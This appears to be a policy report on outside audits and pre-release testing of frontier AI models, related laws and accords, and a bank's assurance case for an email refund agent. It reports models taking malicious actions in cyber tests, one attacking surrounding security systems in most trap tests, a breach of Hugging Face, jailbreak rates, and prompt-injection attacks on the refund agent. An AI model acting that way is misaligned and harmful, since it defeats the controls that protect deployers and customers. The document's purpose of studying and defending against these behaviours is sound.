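The audit would miss three of the six releases, which included five of the nine products. Even the result for Fable 5 would be of little use, because the model was still offline on 30 June and returned the next day with a classifier that the auditor hadn't examined. By the time the results came out, Fable 5.1 had been on sale for 29 days.

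Moving the audit's cut-off date doesn't help much. A cut-off at the end of March would cover only one of the six releases, Opus 4.6. A cut-off at the end of December would cover all six, but by then Opus 4.6 would have been on sale for almost 11 months. Whatever the date, no audit would have covered any of these models on the day customers first got them. The true number of uncovered releases is higher, because the table leaves out models such as Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

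The six releases came 55 days apart on average, while an audit that gives moderate assurance takes several months. The auditor could still examine how Anthropic decides to release a model, since that procedure presumably changed less over the year than the models did.

### How long outside testers get

Outsiders also test models shortly before release, but usually in a hurry. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the access times that developers and testers had published, attributing each figure to a system card or a METR report. The list calls for some caution because miclchen compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6, made only spot checks, and tells readers to consult the original documents.

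| Model and release | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work; first access 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A one-week window |
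| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate time to evaluate a model for most systemic risks and with most evaluation methods. The UK AI Security Institute had three business days for Opus 4.6. METR received GPT-5 20 business days before its release, but worked on it for only about 15 and delivered preliminary results six days before launch. These cases may not be typical, because many developers don't publish how long evaluators had access.

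A short testing window can prevent an outside tester from formally assessing a model, as happened with Apollo and Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Apollo one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo had at most eight working days with the second version, and has indicated that it had less. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and gave no formal assessment. A tester can run existing tests in a few days, but a new kind of model may need new tests that take longer to develop.

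The newest models have probably not done much better. On 7 August, OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra. It released the model on 3 September, after 18 full working days. Testers who started after the announcement therefore had less time than the EU code recommends, although others may have had access earlier.

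Outsiders still found serious problems. Notebookcheck reports that Astra took a range of malicious actions, including writing malicious code, when the UK institute gave it difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges. But a buyer who reads that outsiders "tested the model before release" should check how many days the testing lasted.

### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

Developers' safety frameworks set out how test results lead to release decisions. A developer defines a level of dangerous ability, tests whether a model has reached it, and then judges whether the safeguards are strong enough for that level. It can release the model, restrict some functions or customers, or hold the model back, and OpenAI did all three with Astra within a month.

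Astra would reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Astra having reached this level. It therefore paused internal work with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

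Further tests confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Concerned that the model might have seen the material before, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test, led by experts, Astra built an attack that escaped from a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

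OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient. In its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach to build traps that tested whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that the safeguards were sufficient under its framework. It released Astra two days later but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

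The framework led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. But OpenAI also wrote the definition, ran most of the tests and judged the result. The model refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests, so about one in 12 got past its own refusals, and OpenAI didn't say what rate would have been too low. Other safeguards, such as classifiers, might have caught many of these requests.

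Such a rating can also be good advertising. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* argues that developers have good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", so the government needs to be able to test the models itself. An independent auditor could check whether the rating is exaggerated or understated.

An auditor with access to company emails could also find out whether staff follow the framework under pressure. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' cybersecurity concerns months before the Hugging Face breach. Citing company emails, the newspaper said that executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks.

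### Whether an audit can stop a release

Outside assessors can influence a release but seldom have the power to stop one. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released it anyway. OpenAI itself runs the "blocking" alignment evaluations it introduced for Astra, which the model had to pass before wider use inside the company.

Under the Illinois act, the auditor reports whether the developer has complied but doesn't approve models. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The audit requirement applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Starting in 2027, the act also forbids large developers to deploy a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its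 owners and its contacts, and the penalty for failing to file one is $1,000 a day.

The act could still give some legal force to a developer's own conditions for releasing a model. The state can fine a company for breaking its published framework, which might include a promise not to deploy a model before certain tests are complete. If the developer deployed the model before then, the auditor's report would be evidence for the state's attorney general, but the fine would come months after the release.

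Some laws require particular AI systems to be checked before release, depending on the risk they pose. Vietnam's law requires high-risk systems to undergo audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, for certain high-risk systems. A customer-service assistant would probably not count as high-risk in the EU.

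The clearest case of the US government stopping a frontier model is the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June. The Commerce Department used export controls and did not need an audit to do so. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing models before release. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* points out that the order creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement.

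### The rules and their dates

| Rule | Date | What it adds to outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 | A yearly independent audit |
| California SB 53 | Passed in 2025 | Public risk frameworks and incident reports; no audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in 2026 | Standards for auditors and a state register |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted before the Illinois act | Frameworks and incident reports; no audit |
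| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | A study of how to license auditors |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Conformity assessment of certain systems |
| US testing agreements | May 2026 | Voluntary government tests before release |
| US executive order | June 2026 | Voluntary government tests up to 30 days before release |
| White House accord | September 2026; auditors by 31 December | A voluntary external auditor; no date for finishing |

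Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a very capable model that needed less would not be covered. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess its internal controls in detail, and list the methods and information behind the conclusions. The lead auditor must sign the report.

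The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may forbid note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, although the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, but the Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for the auditor to finish.

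The law is about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Its rule on cybersecurity practices concerns unreleased model weights and doesn't mention customers' data. An entirely favourable audit would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether an email assistant might leak emails from its inbox.

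California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires an audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

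California has begun to regulate auditors. A state agency will convene working groups under SB 813 to set standards for verification organisations, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. AB 1405 creates a register and bans unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on several. A public register would help buyers, who now have to judge an auditor's qualifications themselves.

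In May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The executive order of 2 June asks developers to submit their most powerful models for government tests up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version would have allowed 90 days. Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, about the same as the 20 in the EU code, but the order sets a maximum and the code sets a minimum. The order also gives CAISI no role, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to tell Axios why.

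On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord, which contains four voluntary steps. The companies would introduce "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the reports. The accord also raises the possibility of making these steps law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

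SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell other developers' models to many businesses, aren't among the six companies.

The deadlines are in an awkward order. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, a month after hiring the people who are supposed to check those controls. They also aim to hold the first board review by then, so the directors will probably not have a finished outside audit to read.

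The auditor's task is also vague. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, according to the White House statement, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". This suggests continuous work, whereas the September text called for an assessment of whether the controls worked. A buyer who hears in January that a developer "has an external auditor" will know only that the developer has signed a contract with one.

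### The case for and against mandatory audits

The strongest reason to require audits by law is to give auditors access. A voluntary auditor sees only what the developer agrees to show, and the dispute between OpenAI and Apollo showed how quickly the two sides can disagree about what was agreed. The Illinois act gives the auditor a legal claim to the necessary records. A legal duty also removes a disadvantage for careful companies, because if they spend weeks with auditors, their large competitors must do the same.

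Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on audits and so has an interest in the subject, argues that audits also help developers demonstrate compliance, increase customers' confidence and find weaknesses before they lead to lawsuits. But it warns that a report listing a developer's unsolved problems could guide regulators to them, and that opponents might use it in court. The firm advises developers to consider how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, applies to audits. Companies may respond to these risks by writing less down, which would leave the auditor with less to examine.

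AI audits are often compared to financial audits. The Transparency Coalition points out that accounting firms stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. The case also shows that this incentive can fail, since Andersen had reason to be careful and Enron's investors still lost their money.

Another objection is that lawmakers may write the wrong procedure into law too early. Ziosi and her co-authors call this an evidence dilemma, since acting early could entrench ineffective policies and waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. The Illinois audit is an example, because at the pace of the six releases in the table, Anthropic would release seven more times between November 2026 and the date the audit duty begins.

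The Illinois audit may also reward vague promises. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework will find more violations if the framework is specific. A company can easily break a promise like "we will test every model against 1,000 prompt injections before release", but it is almost impossible to break "we take prompt injection seriously". The act limits this problem by listing the subjects a framework must cover, but it lets the developer set the thresholds.

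The idea has broad political support in Illinois. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and Levi and colleagues warn of a growing patchwork of rules. The act addresses part of this complaint by allowing Illinois to let a developer comply with federal rules instead, if those rules come to require equivalent audits and incident reports, though a voluntary accord would probably not qualify.

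Some critics think audits of any kind are too weak. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Liability would at least give companies a reason to act on auditors' findings, which publicity alone often doesn't.

The case for mandatory audits seems good when they examine how a company makes decisions, but poor when a yearly report is used as evidence that a particular model is safe. Lawmakers could add a short outside review of each significant release, much as Vietnam does for high-risk systems, but this would be expensive. If reviewers spent the EU code's 20 working days on each of Anthropic's six releases, a full-time team would need 24 weeks a year for one developer, and the reviews of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, released three weeks apart, would have overlapped.

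## The evidence file and the decision to deploy

However thoroughly outsiders review a model, the deployer has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for its own use. For example, a bank whose email assistant can also issue refunds may hold a system card, a SOC 2 report and hundreds of its own test results, but none of these explains why the bank should let the assistant pay out money. A written argument that explains this is called an assurance case.

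### The assurance case

An assurance case has four parts: a claim about the system, the evidence for it, an argument that connects the two, and the conditions under which the argument holds. People most often leave out the argument. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that claims and evidence without a sound argument give only the appearance of assurance. Suppose the bank's evidence is a test in which 600 hostile emails all failed. The bank then has to explain why emails written by its security staff resemble those that criminals will send, and why the tested copy of the agent behaves like the one customers will use.

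The claim also has to be specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is mainly about robots, recommends that it name the versions of the system and model, the tools, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority over the system and how much risk is acceptable. The bank might claim that for the next three months, fraudulent refunds will cost it less than $50,000 a year when one version of the model, with listed instructions, classifiers and tools, answers retail customers' emails.

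The bank can then split this into smaller claims, which *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) calls property claims. Examples are that attacks succeed in fewer than 0.5% of attempts, that no automatic refund exceeds $200, and that staff can stop the agent within 15 minutes. The bank would support these with an attack test, an inspection of the payment software and a timed drill, respectively. The refund limit is by far the easiest to establish because ordinary software enforces it.

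*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into types that include tests, comparisons with other systems, records of real operation and explanations of how a model works inside. A deployer can collect the first three itself, but it should be careful when combining results. If the developer's test and the bank's test both used attacks from the same public collection, two clean results provide little more evidence than one.

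How long a case stays valid is partly a matter of judgement. An example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) covers one system and its updates for three months. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) does not let evidence carry over from one deployment to another. Under that rule, a bank cannot count another bank's clean test of the same model as evidence, but if the model failed that test, the attack that worked is still worth trying on the bank's own deployment.

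Assurance cases come from engineering, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that they traditionally rely on a fairly stable product, a stable body of evidence and people who manage the changes. None of these is certain for an agent. The supplier may change a classifier overnight, and the bank may use another model to write its hostile test emails and grade the agent's answers. The paper still regards assurance cases as one of the best tools available, provided someone records which events would invalidate them.

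### What goes in the file

The evidence file holds the documents that the assurance case depends on. The time limits in the table are suggestions for an agent that handles customer email, and no standard sets them. A threat model is a list of who might attack the system, what they want and how they could reach it.

| Item | Claim it supports | Who supplies it | How old it may be | What voids it |
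|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and threat model | The deployer knows what the agent may do and who might attack it | Deployer | 12 months | A new task, tool or group of users |
| Attack tests on the exact version and configuration | Attacks of the tested kinds succeed less often than the agreed limit | Deployer, with the system card as background | 3 months | New weights, classifier, fallback model, instructions or tool |
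| Supplier security | The supplier's controls worked over a stated period | Accountant or certification body, through the supplier | 12 months from the end of the period | A breach, a new host, or a service outside the scope |
| Independent audit report | The developer's claims about its tests and procedures are true | Auditor, through the developer | 12 months for procedures; one release for a model | Any event the auditor lists |
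| Data handling | The supplier keeps and uses data only as agreed | Supplier, in the contract | 6 months since the last check | New terms, a new subcontractor or a new storage region |
| Permissions | The agent can reach only the listed data and actions | Deployer's IT staff | 1 month | A changed account, role or connector |
| Logging | Staff can reconstruct any action the agent took | Deployer, with the supplier's records | 3 months since the last exercise | Missing entries, or a tool that keeps no log |
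| Incident notice | The supplier will report a relevant incident within a set time | Supplier or reseller, in the contract | 12 months since someone tested the contacts | A new reseller, or an incident reported late |
| Rollback and fallback | Staff can stop the agent and carry on without it | Deployer | 3 months since the last drill | The fallback model retires, or trained staff leave |

The deployer supplies or helps supply five of the nine items, so a large part of the file doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. If an item is missing, the file should list the gap and whatever makes up for it. Most buyers will have to write "none available" beside the independent audit and set tighter limits on what the agent may do.

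An incident-notice clause needs to specify when the notice period starts. OpenAI took a week to learn that its models had breached Hugging Face, so a promise to report "within 24 hours of discovery" could still leave a customer uninformed for eight days after a breach. The deployer's own logs may reveal a problem sooner.

The file is also useful after something goes wrong. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises organisations to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". A dated test result signed by a manager protects an organisation much better than a record reconstructed after a customer has complained.

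### Three tiers of stakes

A company that uses a model to polish press releases needs a different evidence file from a bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, recommends judging each use by its possible consequences and by how much authority people give the system. In guidance for its examiners, the OCC (2026) says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

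| | Drafting text | Reading confidential data | Acting on money or health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A first draft of a product description | Summaries of customers' emails | Refunds, or changes to a patient's medication schedule |
| Attack tests | The developer's published results and a short trial | At least 300 hostile messages in the deployer's own system | Enough clean trials to support a calculated loss limit, and an adaptive attacker |
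| Supplier security | Standard contract terms | A current report that covers the service in use | The same, plus answers about each exception and subcontractor |
| Independent audit | Not needed | Desirable | Expected where one exists; otherwise tighter limits |
| Human control | A person edits and sends everything | A person checks samples and all unusual cases | A person approves actions above a fixed limit |
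| Fallback | Staff write the text | Tested each quarter | Tested each quarter, with someone always able to stop the agent |
| Preview allowed? | Yes, without personal or secret data | Only with invented data, unless the supplier's written terms allow more | Only in a simulation that can't reach real accounts or patients |

A use that looks harmless can belong in a higher tier because of the data it involves. An assistant that drafts replies to customers has to read their emails, so it belongs in the middle tier even if a person sends every reply. The limits on previews mostly follow from the suppliers' contract terms. A deployer might use a preview for summaries if those terms allow production use and cover personal data, but using one for refunds is a poor choice because suppliers accept so little liability for previews.

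Some official advice is stricter. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) published joint guidance on agents with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance* (2026), the guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Read literally, this would exclude both higher tiers.

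Under a slightly more flexible passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until testing methods and standards mature. A refund of up to $200 to a customer's own account is fairly easy to contain, and often to reverse. A deployer that goes ahead should still record that it has departed from the agencies' advice, and why.

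### A worked example: the bank's refund agent

The bank wants its agent to read customers' emails and to refund fees and disputed charges. Every input below is an assumption that a real bank would replace with its own figures.

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Tolerable loss from fraudulent refunds | $50,000 a year |
| Hostile messages that try to obtain a refund | 10,000 a year |
| Attack success rate | 0.5% per message |
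| Average loss per successful attack without a cap | $4,000 |
| Refund cap | $200 |
| Fraudulent refunds that a human approver stops | 90% |
| Genuine refund requests | 30,000 a year, averaging $60 |
| Staff time to approve one refund | 2 minutes, costing $1.50 |

The attack success rate is deliberately pessimistic. It is the highest rate still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a test in which all 600 hostile emails failed. At that rate, 10,000 hostile messages a year lead to 50 successful attacks.

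| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected loss per year | Cost of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no approval | 50 × $4,000 | $200,000 | None |
| Approval of every refund, no cap | 50 × 10% × $4,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 |
| $200 cap, no approval | 50 × $200 | $10,000 | None |
| $200 cap and approval of every refund | 50 × 10% × $200 | $1,000 | $45,000 |

Without controls, the expected loss from the agent would be four times the bank's limit. Either control brings the loss below the limit, but the cap is cheaper and more dependable. Only about one refund request in 600 would be a successful attack, and approvers who see hundreds of genuine requests tend to stop reading closely. If they caught half of the fraudulent refunds instead of 90%, the loss with approval alone would rise to $100,000. Adding approval to the cap would prevent $9,000 in fraud but cost $45,000 in staff time.

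The cap also reduces how much testing the bank needs. With the cap, the loss stays within $50,000 as long as fewer than 2.5% of attacks succeed, and 120 clean trials would support a rate that low. Without controls, the rate would have to stay below 0.125%, and the bank would need 2,400 clean trials to support that.

An expected loss is an average, so it can obscure a rare but very large loss. If criminals found one message that worked every time and sent it 10,000 times in a night, the bank would lose $2 million even with the cap. The bank therefore needs a daily limit on all automatic refunds. Genuine requests come to about $4,900 a day, so a limit of $8,000 would rarely delay customers. A mass attack over a three-day weekend could then take at most $24,000. Together with the expected $10,000 from ordinary attacks, that is still within the bank's tolerance.

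None of these limits protects customers' data. If the same 50 attacks each exposed one customer's record, at an assumed cost of $5,000 per record, the loss would be $250,000. To protect the data, the bank needs ordinary software that identifies the sender, gives the agent access only to that customer's record, and blocks replies to any address not on the record.

The bank can reasonably deploy the agent on these terms:

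- The model is generally available, and the bank has pinned its version.
- The payment system, not an instruction to the model, enforces the $200 cap, the daily limit and a maximum of one automatic refund per customer per month.
- Refunds go only to the customer's own account.
- Staff handle larger requests from the original email, without a recommendation from the agent, which an attacker might have influenced.
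- Someone is always on call with the authority and the means to stop the agent.

The decision depends on the number of hostile messages as well as their success rate. If word spread that the agent was an easy target and attacks increased fivefold, the expected loss would reach the $50,000 limit. The bank should set a separate limit for the agent's mistakes with genuine customers. Wrongly granting 1% of their requests would cost $18,000 a year, more than the expected loss from fraud.

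### From test to full release

The bank starts with a copy of the whole application that uses invented customers and can't move real money. Testers send it the 600 hostile emails, then let an adaptive attacker try for several days. They also try to break the limits directly, for instance by asking for $201, requesting two refunds in a month or sending a request from an unknown address. The payment system should reject all of these, whatever the model outputs.

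The next step is a month of shadow operation. If the agent made no serious errors on the month's roughly 2,500 refund requests, the 95% upper bound on its serious error rate would be 0.12%. Comparing the agent's decisions with the staff's would take about 83 hours, at two minutes per request. When the two disagree, reviewers shouldn't assume that the agent is wrong.

A limited release gives little statistical evidence if it is small and short. If the bank opened the agent to 5% of customers for a month, the agent would handle about 125 refund requests and perhaps 42 hostile messages. Even if it made no errors, its true error rate could be as high as 2.4%, and the expected number of successful attacks would be only 0.2. Releasing it to 25% of customers for two months would cover about 1,250 requests, enough to tell a 1% error rate from one of 2% or more with reasonable confidence. A limited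 release is mainly useful for showing what shadow operation can't, such as whether refunds arrive and how customers respond to the agent's replies.

During the limited release, staff approve every refund. Banking regulators call this "human-in-the-loop" control. Afterwards, the bank can move small refunds to "human-on-the-loop" control, in which people watch the agent and can intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that human-on-the-loop control requires a practical ability to step in. The bank would not meet this requirement if alerts went unread over a weekend.

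The bank also writes down in advance what will make it test again:

- A new model version, classifier, fallback model, instruction or tool leads to a full repeat of the attack test.
- A published attack that works on a similar agent leads to a test of that attack within two days.
- Two fraudulent refunds in a week lead to suspension until someone has found the cause. The bank expects about one a week, so this will cause fairly frequent false alarms, and it may later raise the number.
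- Three months without any of these leads to a shorter test with new attacks.

Someone has to be responsible for these decisions. Cao (2026) writes in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that banks need to establish what an agent can do, and also the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. If the person who can stop the agent has a sales target that depends on it, the bank should give that authority to someone else.

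### Official guidance for banks, medical devices and government buyers

American bank regulators have issued a lot of guidance this year but few firm rules on agents. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011 on how banks should check their models. It says that banks won't face supervisory criticism for not complying, and it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel and fast-changing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that these tools still fall under banks' general duties to manage risk. The American Banker commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* is more critical, arguing that bankers must now work out many of the concerns themselves.

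The examiner framework followed on 4 November. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for what US law previously called artificial intelligence. It suggests that banks document, before deployment and after any material change, what an agent may and may not do, who can invoke it, what data it can reach and when people must review or suspend it. Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards. But examiners may base questions on it, and a bank with a good evidence file would have most of the answers ready.

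State agencies supervise most US banks, either alone or alongside other regulators. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, puts the share at about 79% and reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

Singapore has gone further in assigning responsibility. Financial institutions there remain accountable for AI from third parties under new guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). MAS issued the guidelines in October, and they cover all financial institutions and every form of AI, Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. They take effect in October 2027, with some sections following a year later,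 and MAS will consult in 2027 on whether AI agents need more guidance.

According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, the consultation draft also proposed that institutions test third-party AI in their own use cases, with their own data, and do extra testing to compensate for anything the supplier doesn't disclose. This is a sensible rule for any buyer.

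Medical-device regulation deals more directly with software that changes. In guidance from December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" for an AI-enabled device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one and what effects it might have. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works well when the manufacturer controls the model, but poorly when the device is built on a hosted frontier model, because another company decides when the model changes.

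An agent that books hospital appointments would probably not count as a medical device, while one that adjusts insulin doses almost certainly would. A hospital should still put the booking agent in the highest tier if a cancelled appointment could delay urgent treatment.

Two White House memoranda from April 2025 require US government agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. Agencies' contracts must also stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The memoranda rely mainly on the agency's own checks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to add independent audits of frontier developers to their procurement requirements, particularly for health and defence, but this remains a recommendation.

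### Contracts and insurance

A contract can give the deployer information and time, though it can't make a model safer. The most useful clauses for the bank would require notice before any change to the model, classifiers or fallback; prompt notice of incidents; access to current audit reports; and enough warning before retirement to test a replacement. A small customer is unlikely to get a frontier developer to change its standard terms. It may have more success with a reseller, or it can choose between suppliers partly by the terms they already offer.

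Ordinary business insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. The American Banker commentary cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies leave significant gaps. A buyer should ask its insurer in writing whether a refund caused by a hidden instruction counts as fraud, a computer failure or neither.

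Specialised insurance policies now exist. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insured ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, against financial losses from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and data leaks. AIUC bases its cover on AIUC-1, a standard with about 50 requirements, modelled partly on SOC 2. To certify an agent, assessors test it with attacks and audit the company's procedures. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI, a British standards and certification body, describes itself as the auditor of these procedures.

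AIUC-1 testing includes attacks on the agent, so it is more relevant to prompt injection than SOC 2 or ISO 42001. Buyers still need to check which agent, model version, tools and data the certificate covers. ElevenLabs' certificate for a voice agent would provide little evidence about a bank's email agent, even if both used the same model.

AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, compared the scheme to car-crash testing, telling Fortune (2025), "It’s not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it’s independent bodies." The comparison is only partly convincing, because AIUC writes the standard, arranges the certification and sells the insurance, so it gains from every agent that passes. An insurer loses money when a certified agent fails, which gives it a reason to be strict, but traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy and may bear much of any loss.

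The bank should also compare an insurance policy with the losses it expects. If the deductible were $25,000 per incident, the policy would pay nothing for separate $200 refunds, or even for the $24,000 weekend attack. It might still be well worth buying to cover a large data leak.

### Waiting, deploying under limits, or relying on the supplier

The best reason to wait for independent audits is that a deployer's own tests can't reveal some faults, such as a hidden trigger in the weights. But few audits so far have checked for such faults in depth, and the yearly audits that Illinois requires don't begin until 2028.

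Waiting for an audit costs the bank money. If the agent saves staff three minutes on each of the 30,000 refund requests, at $45 an hour, the bank saves $67,500 a year, or $57,500 after the expected fraud. Even an audit that ended all refund fraud would save the bank only $10,000 a year. For this agent, waiting makes sense only if the audit might reveal a much larger danger, such as a serious weakness in how the supplier protects customer data.

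Regulators also recognise that delay carries risks. The OCC wrote in late 2025 that a lack of investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance", according to RegReport's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). By May 2026, it noted that banks might extend their use of agents to material financial decisions, but warned that methods for validating them were still evolving, as quoted in Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, emphasised the danger more, warning that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

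Speed is a good reason to have software enforce limits immediately, and for most uses the case for deploying under such limits seems the strongest. That case is much weaker when a single action could do serious and permanent harm. A $200 cap makes a wrong refund tolerable, but no similar cap exists for a wrong drug dose. Deployers of agents that could do such harm should keep a qualified person in charge of every action or wait to deploy them.

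Relying on the supplier is reasonable for drafting text, where a person checks the result anyway. The supplier knows the model better than any customer and can afford more testing. Relying on it is less reasonable for the higher tiers, because the supplier doesn't know what the agent can reach in the deployer's systems, and its contract probably limits what it will pay if something goes wrong.

Small firms often rely on the supplier because they have no security staff. The April banking guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Certified platforms might help. ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75% of AIUC-1's requirements, and that one agent for property enquiries was certified in four weeks, according to AI News' *ElevenLabs introduces AI agent insurance for enterprise voice AI deployment*. These are the vendor's own figures,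 and a small firm would still have to meet the remaining requirements itself.

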